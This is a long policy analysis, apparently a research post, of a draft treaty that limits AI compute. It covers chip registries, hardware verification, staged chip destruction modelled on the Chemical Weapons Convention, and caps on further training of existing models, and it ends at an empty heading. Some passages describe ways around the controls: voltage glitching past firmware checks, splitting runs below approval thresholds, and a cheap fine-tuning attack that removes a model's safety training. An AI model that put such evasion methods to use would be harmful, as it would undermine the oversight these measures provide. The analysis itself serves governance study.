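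Day 1 is realistic only after long preparation. The appendix assumes that governments already know where their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents are and already have trained staff. Companies could install the monitoring equipment in advance. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to be at the largest sites when the treaty took effect.

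Article V gives governments too long to declare large clusters. In the 120 days allowed, 10,000 H100s could perform about $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. The training ban would already apply, but a government could wait until the last day to declare the cluster.

Article V's deadline is too early for small clusters. Under the appendix, owners are expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, but the search for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents can run until year 2. A government that followed the appendix in good faith could miss the Article V deadline by 20 months. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that moving chips could take longer than finding them, because the receiving facilities may need more space.

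The treaty's deadline is dangerous because honest governments are likely to miss it. On day 121, the United States and China would probably both have unregistered clusters, and neither could easily tell whether the other was late or cheating. The draft allows sanctions, and force as a last resort, against violations aimed at building superintelligence. Drafters could avoid much of this problem by writing two stages into the treaty, with one deadline for reporting chips and a later one for moving them. Scher and colleagues mention staging as an option but warn that it could give states more opportunities to hide chips. That risk seems acceptable for the smallest clusters, provided inspectors watch for owners who combine them into larger ones.

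### A census from the manufacturers' records

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a looser plan. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, combine a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra processor that observes what an AI chip does. The processor could attest, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure.

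Existing chips lack this equipment. Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of them, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Owners would then send back some chips for retrofitting, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the others. The plan has no deadlines and doesn't specify how many chips owners should send back. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, as long as nobody could stockpile them for large clusters.

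They would register even fairly small holdings of data-centre chips. Registration is a small burden, and if old chips later prove more dangerous than expected, governments will know where to apply stricter rules. They expect high but not perfect coverage, because the few companies that own most of the chips already keep records for export controls, but a government could pressure its companies to falsify records.

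A census based on manufacturers' sales records gives inspectors a list of chips that doesn't depend on the owners' honesty. But it can miss where resold or smuggled chips ended up, because a manufacturer's record may lead only to the first buyer. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their plan combines sales records with owners' declarations, which seems better than relying on either alone.

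Random inspections can be effective even if inspectors see only a tiny fraction of the registered chips. If they check a share $p$ of them and $n$ chips are missing or altered, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for testing newly made devices, but it also applies to inspections. If inspectors check one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of noticing that an owner has removed 1,000 chips. If 5,000 are missing, the chance is over 99%. The formula only works for chips on the register.

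*Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, also proposes a registry. In Ansari's account, it adds tamper-proof caps that would stop a chip after a set amount of computation. He thinks registries are achievable with ordinary engineering, while metering on the chip still needs research. A government could therefore register existing chips years before it could cap them this way.

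### What engineers can add to existing chips

Petrie and Aarne examine several ways to retrofit a chip that is already in a data centre:

- Seals, cameras and tamper-evident enclosures would show whether someone had opened or altered the hardware. They estimate that a basic version could be ready in one to three years. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but doing so across a large part of a data centre without detection would be difficult.
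- A new network card could inspect the data that passes between servers. Other companies can make these cards, as Amazon already does for its own data centres, so this option depends less on the chip's designer. A separate processor in a spare slot is easier to add but sees less of the data.
- New firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could make a chip stop unless it regularly received a fresh licence. The manufacturer would have to sign the update and owners would have to install it. An attacker with physical access may be able to bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.
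- Software can use security features already on some processors to produce signed records of a training run. This is the fastest option, but it can't stop an owner from running other software without the records.

If the parts fit easily into existing data centres, Petrie and Aarne think a full system could be in use within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for new chips with built-in controls. They estimate that designing and producing these chips would take one to four years, and displacing older chips in frontier development another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could be faster, taking one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

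All of these estimates are much longer than 120 days. A treaty that took effect before the technology was ready would have to rely at first on inspectors, cameras and shutdowns. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. The world's chips were worth $200 billion at the end of 2025, on the low valuation used earlier. The upper cost estimate is 0.05% of that, so there is a good case for starting development before governments agree on a treaty.

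Rival governments would need more than money to trust the result. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no international body supervised the production of existing chips. China and the United States might each suspect a hidden weakness in the other's security processors. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments share the designs and source code, and take apart a sample of the components to check that they match what was shared.

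### What exists in 2026

Checking a chip's location is the closest of these tools to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the round-trip time $t$ limits the distance to the chip:

$$d \leq \frac{c \, t}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has security features that could support such a system. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that data-centre operators could choose to install.

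Location checks would help inspectors confirm that registered chips had not left the country. They would not show which building the chips were in or what the chips were doing, and a hidden chip would not reply to them.

Tools for checking what chips compute are less advanced. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, but Ansari's April 2026 review still describes flexHEG attestation and proof of training as being at the research stage. Nvidia's H100 can run jobs in a protected mode and sign a report on its configuration. According to the review, this did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, which include all frontier training runs.

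Governments have also withdrawn some requirements. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export rules that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres running advanced American models. Petrie and colleagues hoped that such rules would create demand for chips that could verify their own location and use. The Trump administration rescinded the rules in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

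### Secrecy, military data centres and the burden on owners

A register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Defence ministries would notice this, and the objection is serious because Scher and colleagues want the chips to be easy to disable if a government breaks the agreement. But satellites can already see the largest data centres, so the register would reveal more about smaller ones. Rivals have also accepted this kind of exposure before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons.

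Companies would worry more about their models, training data and customers. The draft would limit inspectors to the information they need and, for supervised training runs, forbid them to remove data or storage devices. FlexHEGs could protect secrets better, because the extra processor would do the checking and report only the result. Until FlexHEGs exist, inspectors often won't be able to get all the information the treaty requires without seeing more than the owner wants.

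Military and intelligence data centres are the most difficult case because many have more than 16 H100-equivalents and their owners may refuse any foreign inspection. The draft doesn't exempt them from the register, but it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might find this unfair. The arrangement also gives inspectors the least access to the places where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Drafters could limit the risk by capping the total capacity that a government may classify as sensitive. The cap would have to be low, since even 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in 12 days.

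Monitoring would be a modest burden for the largest companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and a data centre worth billions of dollars could accommodate a similar arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A university lab with 20 H100s would have a harder time, because it would probably lose direct access to its machines, and moving a server would require two weeks' notice and an international agency's approval. Lighter rules for clusters below 100 H100-equivalents, such as registration and occasional visits, would spare many small owners these difficulties but would be somewhat less safe.

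Even perfect monitoring would not stop a government that openly expelled the inspectors and kept its chips. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable, but a government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues consider stronger measures, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. They rely instead on the threat of sanctions and force, and accept a shorter breakout time so that people can keep using the chips.

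## Destroying or retiring existing chips in stages

A treaty could go beyond monitoring and require owners to permanently retire some or all of their chips. The main argument for this is that a government could expel inspectors from its data centres and regain full use of monitored chips the same day. If the owners had already destroyed the chips, the government would first have to make new ones. Earlier treaties have required governments to give up weapons they already had. The naval powers scrapped dozens of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its parties to destroy their whole stockpiles.

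### How long a state would need to break out

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Other governments have that long to notice the attempt, decide what to do and stop it. If a state seizes monitored chips, its breakout time includes the training run. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, so the table uses $10^{27}$ FLOP as an illustration. This is a thousand times the MIRI draft's training limit. The table assumes the same chip speed as the draft's calculations.

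| H100-equivalents a state still has | Time for a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.2 days |
| 1 million | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 32 years |

The real times would be longer than those in the table, because developers also need time for experiments and lose efficiency when they use millions of chips on one job. But the table shows that destroying half the chips only doubles the time. China could finish this run in about 10 days with its estimated 1.12 million H100-equivalents. It would need 19 days if it destroyed 45% of them, and almost three years if it destroyed 99%. Most of the security benefit comes at the end of a destruction programme, so a programme that stalled halfway would cost owners a lot and achieve little.

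Better algorithms shorten breakout time again. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one year of progress cancels out the destruction of two-thirds of the chips. The MIRI draft restricts AI research partly for this reason, and a treaty that required chips to be destroyed would have to restrict it too.

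Once the chips are gone, breakout time depends on factories. At 2026 production rates, a state with a large chip industry could replace a destroyed stock within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they assume that the world has decommissioned the supply chain as well as the chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the memory used with them. A state starting from nothing would have to reproduce much of this supply chain. China already has part of one and would probably need less time than most. A treaty that destroyed chips but left the factories running would shift power towards the few countries that have factories.

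### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips but decided against it. They accept that doing so would give other governments much more time to intervene, but do not think it is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips", since they expect inspectors could track chips and check their use. Under their draft, people can keep using existing models, and states have a reason to join because members may keep and make chips under supervision. They describe the plan as a balance between effectiveness and political viability, and concede it may not be the best.

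Supporters of elimination can reply that monitoring is difficult, because inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference on millions of working chips, mostly with tools still at the research stage. If AI chips were illegal, inspectors would only have to find out whether a building contained any, and would not need to see anyone's data or models. Hidden clusters would also be harder to run, because there would be no legal trade in spare parts and no legal data centres to explain the deliveries.

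Eliminating chips could also make a crisis less dangerous. If a state could finish its run within two weeks of expelling the inspectors, rivals would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and air strikes within days, probably with poor information. The MIRI draft explicitly allows pre-emptive attacks as a last resort. If the state had to build factories first, its rivals could spend years on diplomacy and sanctions before they considered force.

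Eliminating existing chips would certainly mean losing their use, while the benefit depends on nearly everyone complying. A government that secretly kept 100,000 chips while others destroyed theirs would have a lead that nobody could match until the chip factories were running again. Replacing the chips would also be slow, and people would want them again once developers could build superintelligence safely.

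MIRI's choice looks less secure now that models are much better at AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that checking how people use chips would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models kept improving before a treaty took effect. If inspectors can't tell harmless inference from automated AI research, governments have to switch the chips off or accept the risk. This is a good reason to retire some chips, but a weaker reason to destroy chips that inspectors can monitor well.

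### What the Chemical Weapons Convention required

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* is the clearest example of destruction in stages. It requires a state to declare its weapons within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it, giving exact locations, quantities and a general plan for destruction. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declaration on site, and from that point the weapons may leave storage only for a destruction plant. The weapons were therefore under inspection long before any state had to destroy them. Factories that make chemical weapons must stop work at once and close within 90 days.

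The timetable is in the part of the treaty's verification annex that opens with the OPCW's *A. Declarations*. It divides weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX. States had to start destroying these within two years and meet four deadlines, counted from the Convention's entry into force in April 1997. They had five years to destroy the other two categories, which cover weapons based on less dangerous chemicals, unfilled munitions and related equipment.

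| Share of Category 1 weapons | Deadline in the treaty | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| 20% | 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | 2007, or 2012 with an extension | 2023 | 2017 |

The first target was low because states had to build and test a destruction plant before they could destroy much. According to the annex, the order of destruction should also build confidence early and leave no state less secure during the process.

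A state that expected to miss an intermediate deadline could ask for more time at least 180 days before it, but still had to catch up by the next one. To extend the final deadline, it had to apply by the end of the ninth year with an explanation and a detailed plan. The other parties could extend that deadline from 10 years to at most 15, and the state then had to report its progress every 90 days.

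Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents to the OPCW. Russia had just under 40,000 tonnes and the United States just under 28,000. Both obtained extensions to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed, but missed that deadline too. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia about 62%. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. The OPCW then confirmed that the eight states had destroyed everything they had declared, though Syria's declaration was incomplete.

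The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the owner of chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, normally, for verifying the destruction. The US Army estimated in 1985 that its programme would cost $1.7 billion, and the final cost was around $40 billion. American law barred the Army from moving the weapons between states, so it needed separate plants at nine sites. Many people living nearby objected to incinerators, and in 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to look for other methods for its sites in Colorado and Kentucky. Destruction began in Colorado in 2015 and in Kentucky in 2019. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and didn't open its first plant, built with foreign help, until December 2002.

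The other parties didn't punish either government for missing the 2012 deadline. They had agreed in 2011 that destruction could continue with extra reporting. They could be patient because inspectors had counted the weapons, kept returning to the storage sites and could see the stockpiles shrinking. A chip treaty that postponed both inspection and destruction would give its parties much less reason to trust a government that missed a deadline.

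### Why each deadline is a percentage

The annex bases the order of destruction on a "principle of levelling out", which it doesn't define. For Category 1 weapons, every state has to destroy the same minimum percentage by the same date. If two states start with stocks $A$ and $B$ and each destroys a share $p$, the ratio between them stays the same:

$$\frac{(1-p)A}{(1-p)B} = \frac{A}{B}$$

Russia started with 40,000 tonnes and the United States with 28,000. Destroying 45% of each stockpile leaves 22,000 and 15,400 tonnes. Russia still has about 1.4 times as much, and the gap has fallen from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600. If each had destroyed 25,000 tonnes instead, Russia would have 15,000 left and the United States 3,000, a ratio of five to one. A government that expected to be that far behind partway through would have good reason not to start.

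Even when every party must destroy the same percentage, a party can gain an advantage by choosing what to destroy first. The timetable doesn't specify the order in which a state must destroy its Category 1 weapons, so a government could begin with leaking old shells and keep its best weapons until the end. Chip owners could do the same if a treaty's deadlines were based on the number of chips. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and 500,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, which are about a third as fast. If it retires every A100, it gives up half its chips but only 24% of its computing capacity. Setting the deadlines in H100-equivalents would prevent this.

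Equal percentage cuts would preserve the large American lead, which China might not accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention used a different method for factories producing the most dangerous chemicals. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* requires capacity to fall to agreed levels by the end of the eighth year, with the excess removed in equal cuts, and to zero by the end of the tenth. If negotiators set one such level for all countries' chips, American owners would have to give up far more than Chinese ones, and Washington would probably refuse. Equal percentages seem easier to agree on, but they don't settle whether the starting positions are fair.

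### Old weapons and converted factories

The Convention has separate rules for weapons left over from earlier wars. It defines "old" chemical weapons as those made before 1925 and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use. States declare these weapons but may dispose of the pre-1925 ones as toxic waste. They need not declare weapons buried on their territory before 1977 that remain buried, or weapons dumped at sea before 1985. A state that abandoned weapons in another country without that country's consent must pay to destroy them. Japan is still clearing weapons that its army left in China by 1945, and the OPCW has extended Japan's deadline several times.

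A similar exception for chips should depend on whether they still work. Drafters could set a simple cutoff date for First World War shells because they had little military value left. An old AI chip may run as well as it did when new, so an exception based only on age would leave usable chips outside the treaty.

Governments could also ask to convert a weapons factory to peaceful use instead of demolishing it. Those that converted one had to destroy all the specialised equipment and, for ten years after the conversion, let inspectors in at any time. Article V of the Convention effectively regulates breakout time by requiring that a converted factory be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than an ordinary chemical plant. The parties declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

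A data-centre building could pass the same test once the AI chips were gone, because ordinary servers need power and cooling too. Converting the chips is harder, because an operator who has installed slow cables between them can replace the cables within days. Even permanently slower links might not be enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, on H800s, a version of the H100 whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export rules.

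### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

Weapons uranium was easier to convert. In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted it from around 90% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, to less than 5%, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. American utilities used the fuel to produce about a tenth of the country's electricity for many years. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion from the deal, which began when its government badly needed money.

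A country with enrichment plants can reverse the dilution, but Russia could not recover uranium that American reactors had already used. The purchase was therefore a much stronger commitment than storing the same uranium in Russia under inspection. But disputes over payment interrupted deliveries in the 1990s. The agreement also never covered all of Russia's weapons uranium, and Russia still has thousands of warheads.

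Scher and colleagues suggest that governments also buy working AI chips to put in monitored facilities, and pay a lower price for broken ones so that inspectors can certify their destruction. They also mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew from the agreement. The original owner could keep using the chips remotely. This would help only if the host was less likely to seize the chips than the owner's government, and there may be few hosts that both Washington and Beijing trust.

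### How chips differ from chemical weapons

Chips are far easier to destroy than nerve agents. An industrial shredder like those recyclers use for hard drives could destroy chips. If each machine took ten seconds per chip, ten machines could destroy a million chips in 12 days. Owners would need more time to remove the chips from their servers and move customers' work elsewhere, and inspectors would have to check each batch, but the whole process should take less than ten years.

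Persuading the owners would be much harder. Governments owned the chemical weapons and had no peaceful use for them. In 1985, eight years before the Convention opened for signature, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. Most AI chips belong to private companies that earn money from them. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, but would have to pay compensation. On the low valuation used earlier, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was worth five times the cost of the American chemical programme.

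Destroying chips later would cost less, because chips eventually wear out and quickly lose value as faster ones appear. But a long schedule would leave today's chips in use for most of their working lives, so owners would be destroying chips they were about to replace anyway. If the purpose is to lengthen breakout time, a chip treaty needs firm limits on new production and a shorter schedule than the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

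### A schedule that starts with chips inspectors can't monitor

A treaty could begin with the chips that inspectors can't monitor adequately, which owners would already have to switch off under the MIRI draft. Owners lose less by giving up idle chips than by giving up working ones, and other governments gain more, because these are the chips they know least about. A schedule along the lines of the Chemical Weapons Convention might look like this:

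| Deadline | What owners do |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Switch off and seal chips that inspectors can't yet monitor |
| Month 6 | Destroy a trial batch of broken, surplus and confiscated chips |
| Year 1 | Destroy sealed chips that inspectors have no realistic prospect of monitoring |
| Year 3 | Destroy or replace all other chips that inspectors still can't monitor |
| Year 5 | If the parties judge that monitoring is failing, start retiring the rest in equal percentages of capacity |

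The order of the stages matters more than their exact dates. Like the Convention's 1% target, the trial batch would be meant to test the procedures before much depended on them.

This order would affect some countries more than others. Suppose one party has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can't monitor 10% of them, while another has 1 million and inspectors can't monitor 30%. Retiring the unmonitorable chips would leave the parties with 9 million and 700,000, increasing the larger party's advantage from 10:1 to almost 13:1. The larger party could restore the original ratio by retiring another 2 million working chips, but that would be expensive. Letting both parties replace what they retire with chips that inspectors can monitor would be much cheaper, though it would not reduce the total.

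*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one possible replacement. Each new chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each of which would block an essential operation unless it had recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like the H100. If a government expelled the inspectors, the licensing body could stop issuing licences, and the chips would stop working once their remaining allowance ran out.

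If this worked, it would provide much of the security of destroying the chips while letting people keep using them. But Petrie designed it mainly to stop a well-funded private group, and treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case. These circuits can't be added to existing chips, and licences enforced by firmware are easier to bypass. Replacing old chips is therefore more secure than updating them, provided inspectors make sure owners destroy the old ones.

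Under any staged schedule, chips in military data centres closed to inspectors would be among the first destroyed or retired. Defence ministries would probably demand an exemption, which would need a low cap, as it would if the chips were monitored instead.

### Destruction certificates and the rule on withdrawal

The MIRI draft forbids parties to destroy chips without supervision, to stop owners from hiding chips that they report as destroyed. The Technical Body would have to approve the method and oversee the work, and the party would then submit a destruction certificate. The same procedure would apply to chips that owners make permanently inoperable without shredding them.

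The draft leaves the details to an annex. Checking serial numbers would not be enough, because someone could attach a genuine label to a worthless board. Inspectors could switch on a random sample just before destruction and have each chip sign a message with its secret key, as in the location checks described earlier. If 1,000 of the chips were fake, testing one chip in 200 would give inspectors a 99% chance of finding at least one fake. They would also have to watch the chips from the test until they were shredded.

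The draft's strictest rule on existing chips is that a departing state must give up or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during its year of notice. Anything it gives up must go to a location outside its territory approved by the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, but a state that has completed its destruction programme has no declared weapons left to take with it.

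The rule might work for a small country that imports its chips and fears sanctions or attack, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to obey it. If the United States withdrew, it would have to disable most of the world's AI chips or send them somewhere that China had approved. The draft would allow other states to use force if the departing state tried to build superintelligence, but attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely dangerous. In the year between notice and departure, a state with a million H100-equivalents could complete the $10^{27}$ FLOP run about 30 times. Neither power would be safe from the other's withdrawal unless most of the other's chips had been destroyed or reliably locked before it gave notice.

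## What to do with models that are already trained

A state that leaves a treaty may still have every model it ever trained, even if inspectors watched it shred its chips. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so they fit on one ordinary drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy them in 11 minutes. Anyone with the file can skip the training run, which took months on thousands of chips.

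### Why the rules for chips don't work for models

All the options for chips depend on a chip being in only one place at a time. Inspectors can count chips, seal them and match their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. There are no comparable records of how many copies of a model exist, so inspectors have no total to compare with an owner's declaration.

The closest equivalent to a serial number for a trained model is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so an owner could easily disguise a copy. But if owners submitted the hash of each model when the treaty took effect, inspectors could later check whether the model running in a data centre was the original or a modified version.

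Destruction is even harder to verify. An inspector can confirm that one drive no longer holds a model by having the owner fill it with random data and read the data back. But developers keep backups, compressed versions and intermediate versions saved during training, and an employee or a spy may have taken a copy. Staged cuts like those the Chemical Weapons Convention required would be pointless, because an owner who deletes 45% of a model's copies can still do everything they could do before.

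Deleting every copy of a model would be a large concession, since the owner could recreate it only with a training run that the treaty forbids. But rivals would have to assume that a copy survived, so the owner would get little in return. A treaty has more control over how people use the weights, because a model can't run without chips, and running a large one for many users or training it further takes many chips.

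### Open-weight, hosted and unreleased models

Drafters have four main options for an already-trained model. They can let people keep using it, limit further training, require secure custody with monitored use, or require its withdrawal or deletion. The effect of each option depends on who already has the weights.

| Treatment | Open-weight models | Models served only by their developer | Unreleased models |
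|---|---|---|---|
| Continued use | Unavoidable, at least on small clusters | Easy to allow, and the developer can keep logs | Easy to allow, but outsiders may not know the model exists |
| Limits on further training | Enforceable only for large runs | Enforceable at monitored sites | Enforceable at monitored sites if the developer declares the model |
| Secure custody | Too late | Feasible, but earlier copies may exist | Feasible, and easier because few people need access |
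| Withdrawal or deletion | Websites can remove the file, but copies remain | The service can stop within hours, but nobody can prove deletion | There is no public service to stop, and nobody can prove deletion |

Model weights cannot be recalled once they are published. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs can run compressed versions on consumer hardware. Many of the models on the site are modified versions of others. Removing the originals from websites would inconvenience casual users, but not a government or company that had kept a copy.

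If a model is available only through its developer's servers, users send requests and receive answers without holding the weights. The developer can log requests, refuse some and close accounts. Users may still be able to modify the model if the developer sells fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training on the customer's own examples. The cheap attack on safety training described earlier worked on an open-weight model and, through a fine-tuning service, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

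The first declaration under a treaty has to include models that developers have never released. These models are the easiest to guard and to hide, and they may also be the most capable, because developers test and use new models internally before selling them.

### The MIRI draft's lower cap for old models

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but limit further training. Their draft counts any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, and bans post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. The limit for new models is ten times higher, at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) and large automated searches for better settings.

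They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Since the weights of many are public, they think a treaty can't stop people from using these models but can stop them from making large modifications. A lower cap for old models makes sense because a developer that begins a new model under the agreement can use at most $10^{24}$ FLOP, while the owner of a model already trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP can build on all of that.

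The cap still allows a good deal of training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the cap allows

$$\frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 7 \times 10^{10}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

That is 240 billion tokens, enough to teach the model a new language or a technical specialty. The owner could also repair safety faults, which a complete ban on changes would prevent. Larger upgrades would probably exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 to reason, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$. The difference suggests that the reasoning training took several times $10^{23}$ FLOP, though this is a rough estimate because both figures are rounded.

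The cap is harder to enforce than the limit on new models. The table shows how long an owner would need to reach each threshold with 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, and with 8, its possible lower limit.

| Threshold | Training computation | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision begins | $10^{22}$ FLOP | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| Ban on further training of old models | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 73 days | 146 days |
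| Ban on training new models | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 years | 4 years |

An owner with 16 chips would therefore need two years to exceed the limit on new models but less than eleven weeks to exceed the limit on old models. After the first week the owner would also be violating the duty to report the run, but inspectors would have no equipment on site to detect this. To give the limit on old models the same two years of protection, the treaty would have to require monitoring of every cluster above 1.6 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters below 100 H100-equivalents to be difficult to find.

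The protection is also weaker against the more worrying activity, which is further training of an existing frontier model. After two years of secret training on 16 chips, a cheat who started from nothing would have a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3, while one who started with a frontier model's weights would have an improved frontier model after 73 days.

Limited memory makes this kind of cheating harder. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the running calculations that adjust them. The draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes for an unmonitored cluster is enough for about 80 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-405B would need five times as much memory. An owner can get around this by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed, which usually changes the model less, or by moving data in and out of slower memory, which takes longer.

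A cap of this size cannot protect a model's safeguards, because an attacker needs so few training examples to remove them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on even a hundred examples of 1,000 tokens each would take only about $4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, less than one two-millionth of the cap. The cap can slow the growth of a model's abilities, but drafters worried about misuse of its existing abilities need other measures.

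The draft's wording also has gaps. Articles II and IV limit the size of each training run but not the total across runs. Any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse a suspicious series. Smaller runs need no approval, so an owner could do eleven runs of $9.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which total more than $10^{23}$. A cumulative limit for each old model would fix this, at least where inspectors can see the owner's training. The definition of post-training also covers new models, although according to the commentary the lower cap is meant for old ones.

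A developer can improve an old model without training it, by giving it better instructions and tools or letting it use more computation on each answer. The draft restricts research on more efficient ways of running models, but an owner who applied known techniques would not come near any FLOP limit.

### A grace period in European law

The European Union gave existing models extra time to comply with its AI Act. Under Article 111, companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. By the 2027 deadline, developers of the older models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. For the most capable models, they must also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect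 the weights.

Some of these duties are difficult to meet years after training. A developer may no longer know exactly what data it used, and removing the influence of particular data from a finished model may be impossible. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't require companies to retrain old models or make them "unlearn" data where that isn't feasible, but companies must disclose and justify any missing information. A treaty could treat old training records the same way. Otherwise, developers with missing records would be in breach from the start unless they invented them.

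European law restricts modifications much less than the MIRI draft does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so its threshold is about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 17 times MIRI's cap. Even above the threshold, the modifier only has to document the changes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the rule is designed to spare small companies paperwork. A proportional rule would be a mistake in a treaty meant to limit abilities, because it gives the largest allowance to the models that took the most computation to train.

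Article 111 has a different rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. This is close to the MIRI approach, in which people can keep using an old model if they leave it mostly unchanged.

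A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act did not change the deadline for old general-purpose models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July and reports that it delayed key obligations, including those for high-risk systems. Because the exemption for old high-risk systems depends on when those rules begin, the delay also exempted more systems. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026 received a short grace period, until 2 December, to start marking their output as artificial. A treaty that ties its cut-off date to the start of its own rules could likewise exempt more models each time negotiators postpone those rules.

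### The American withdrawal of June 2026

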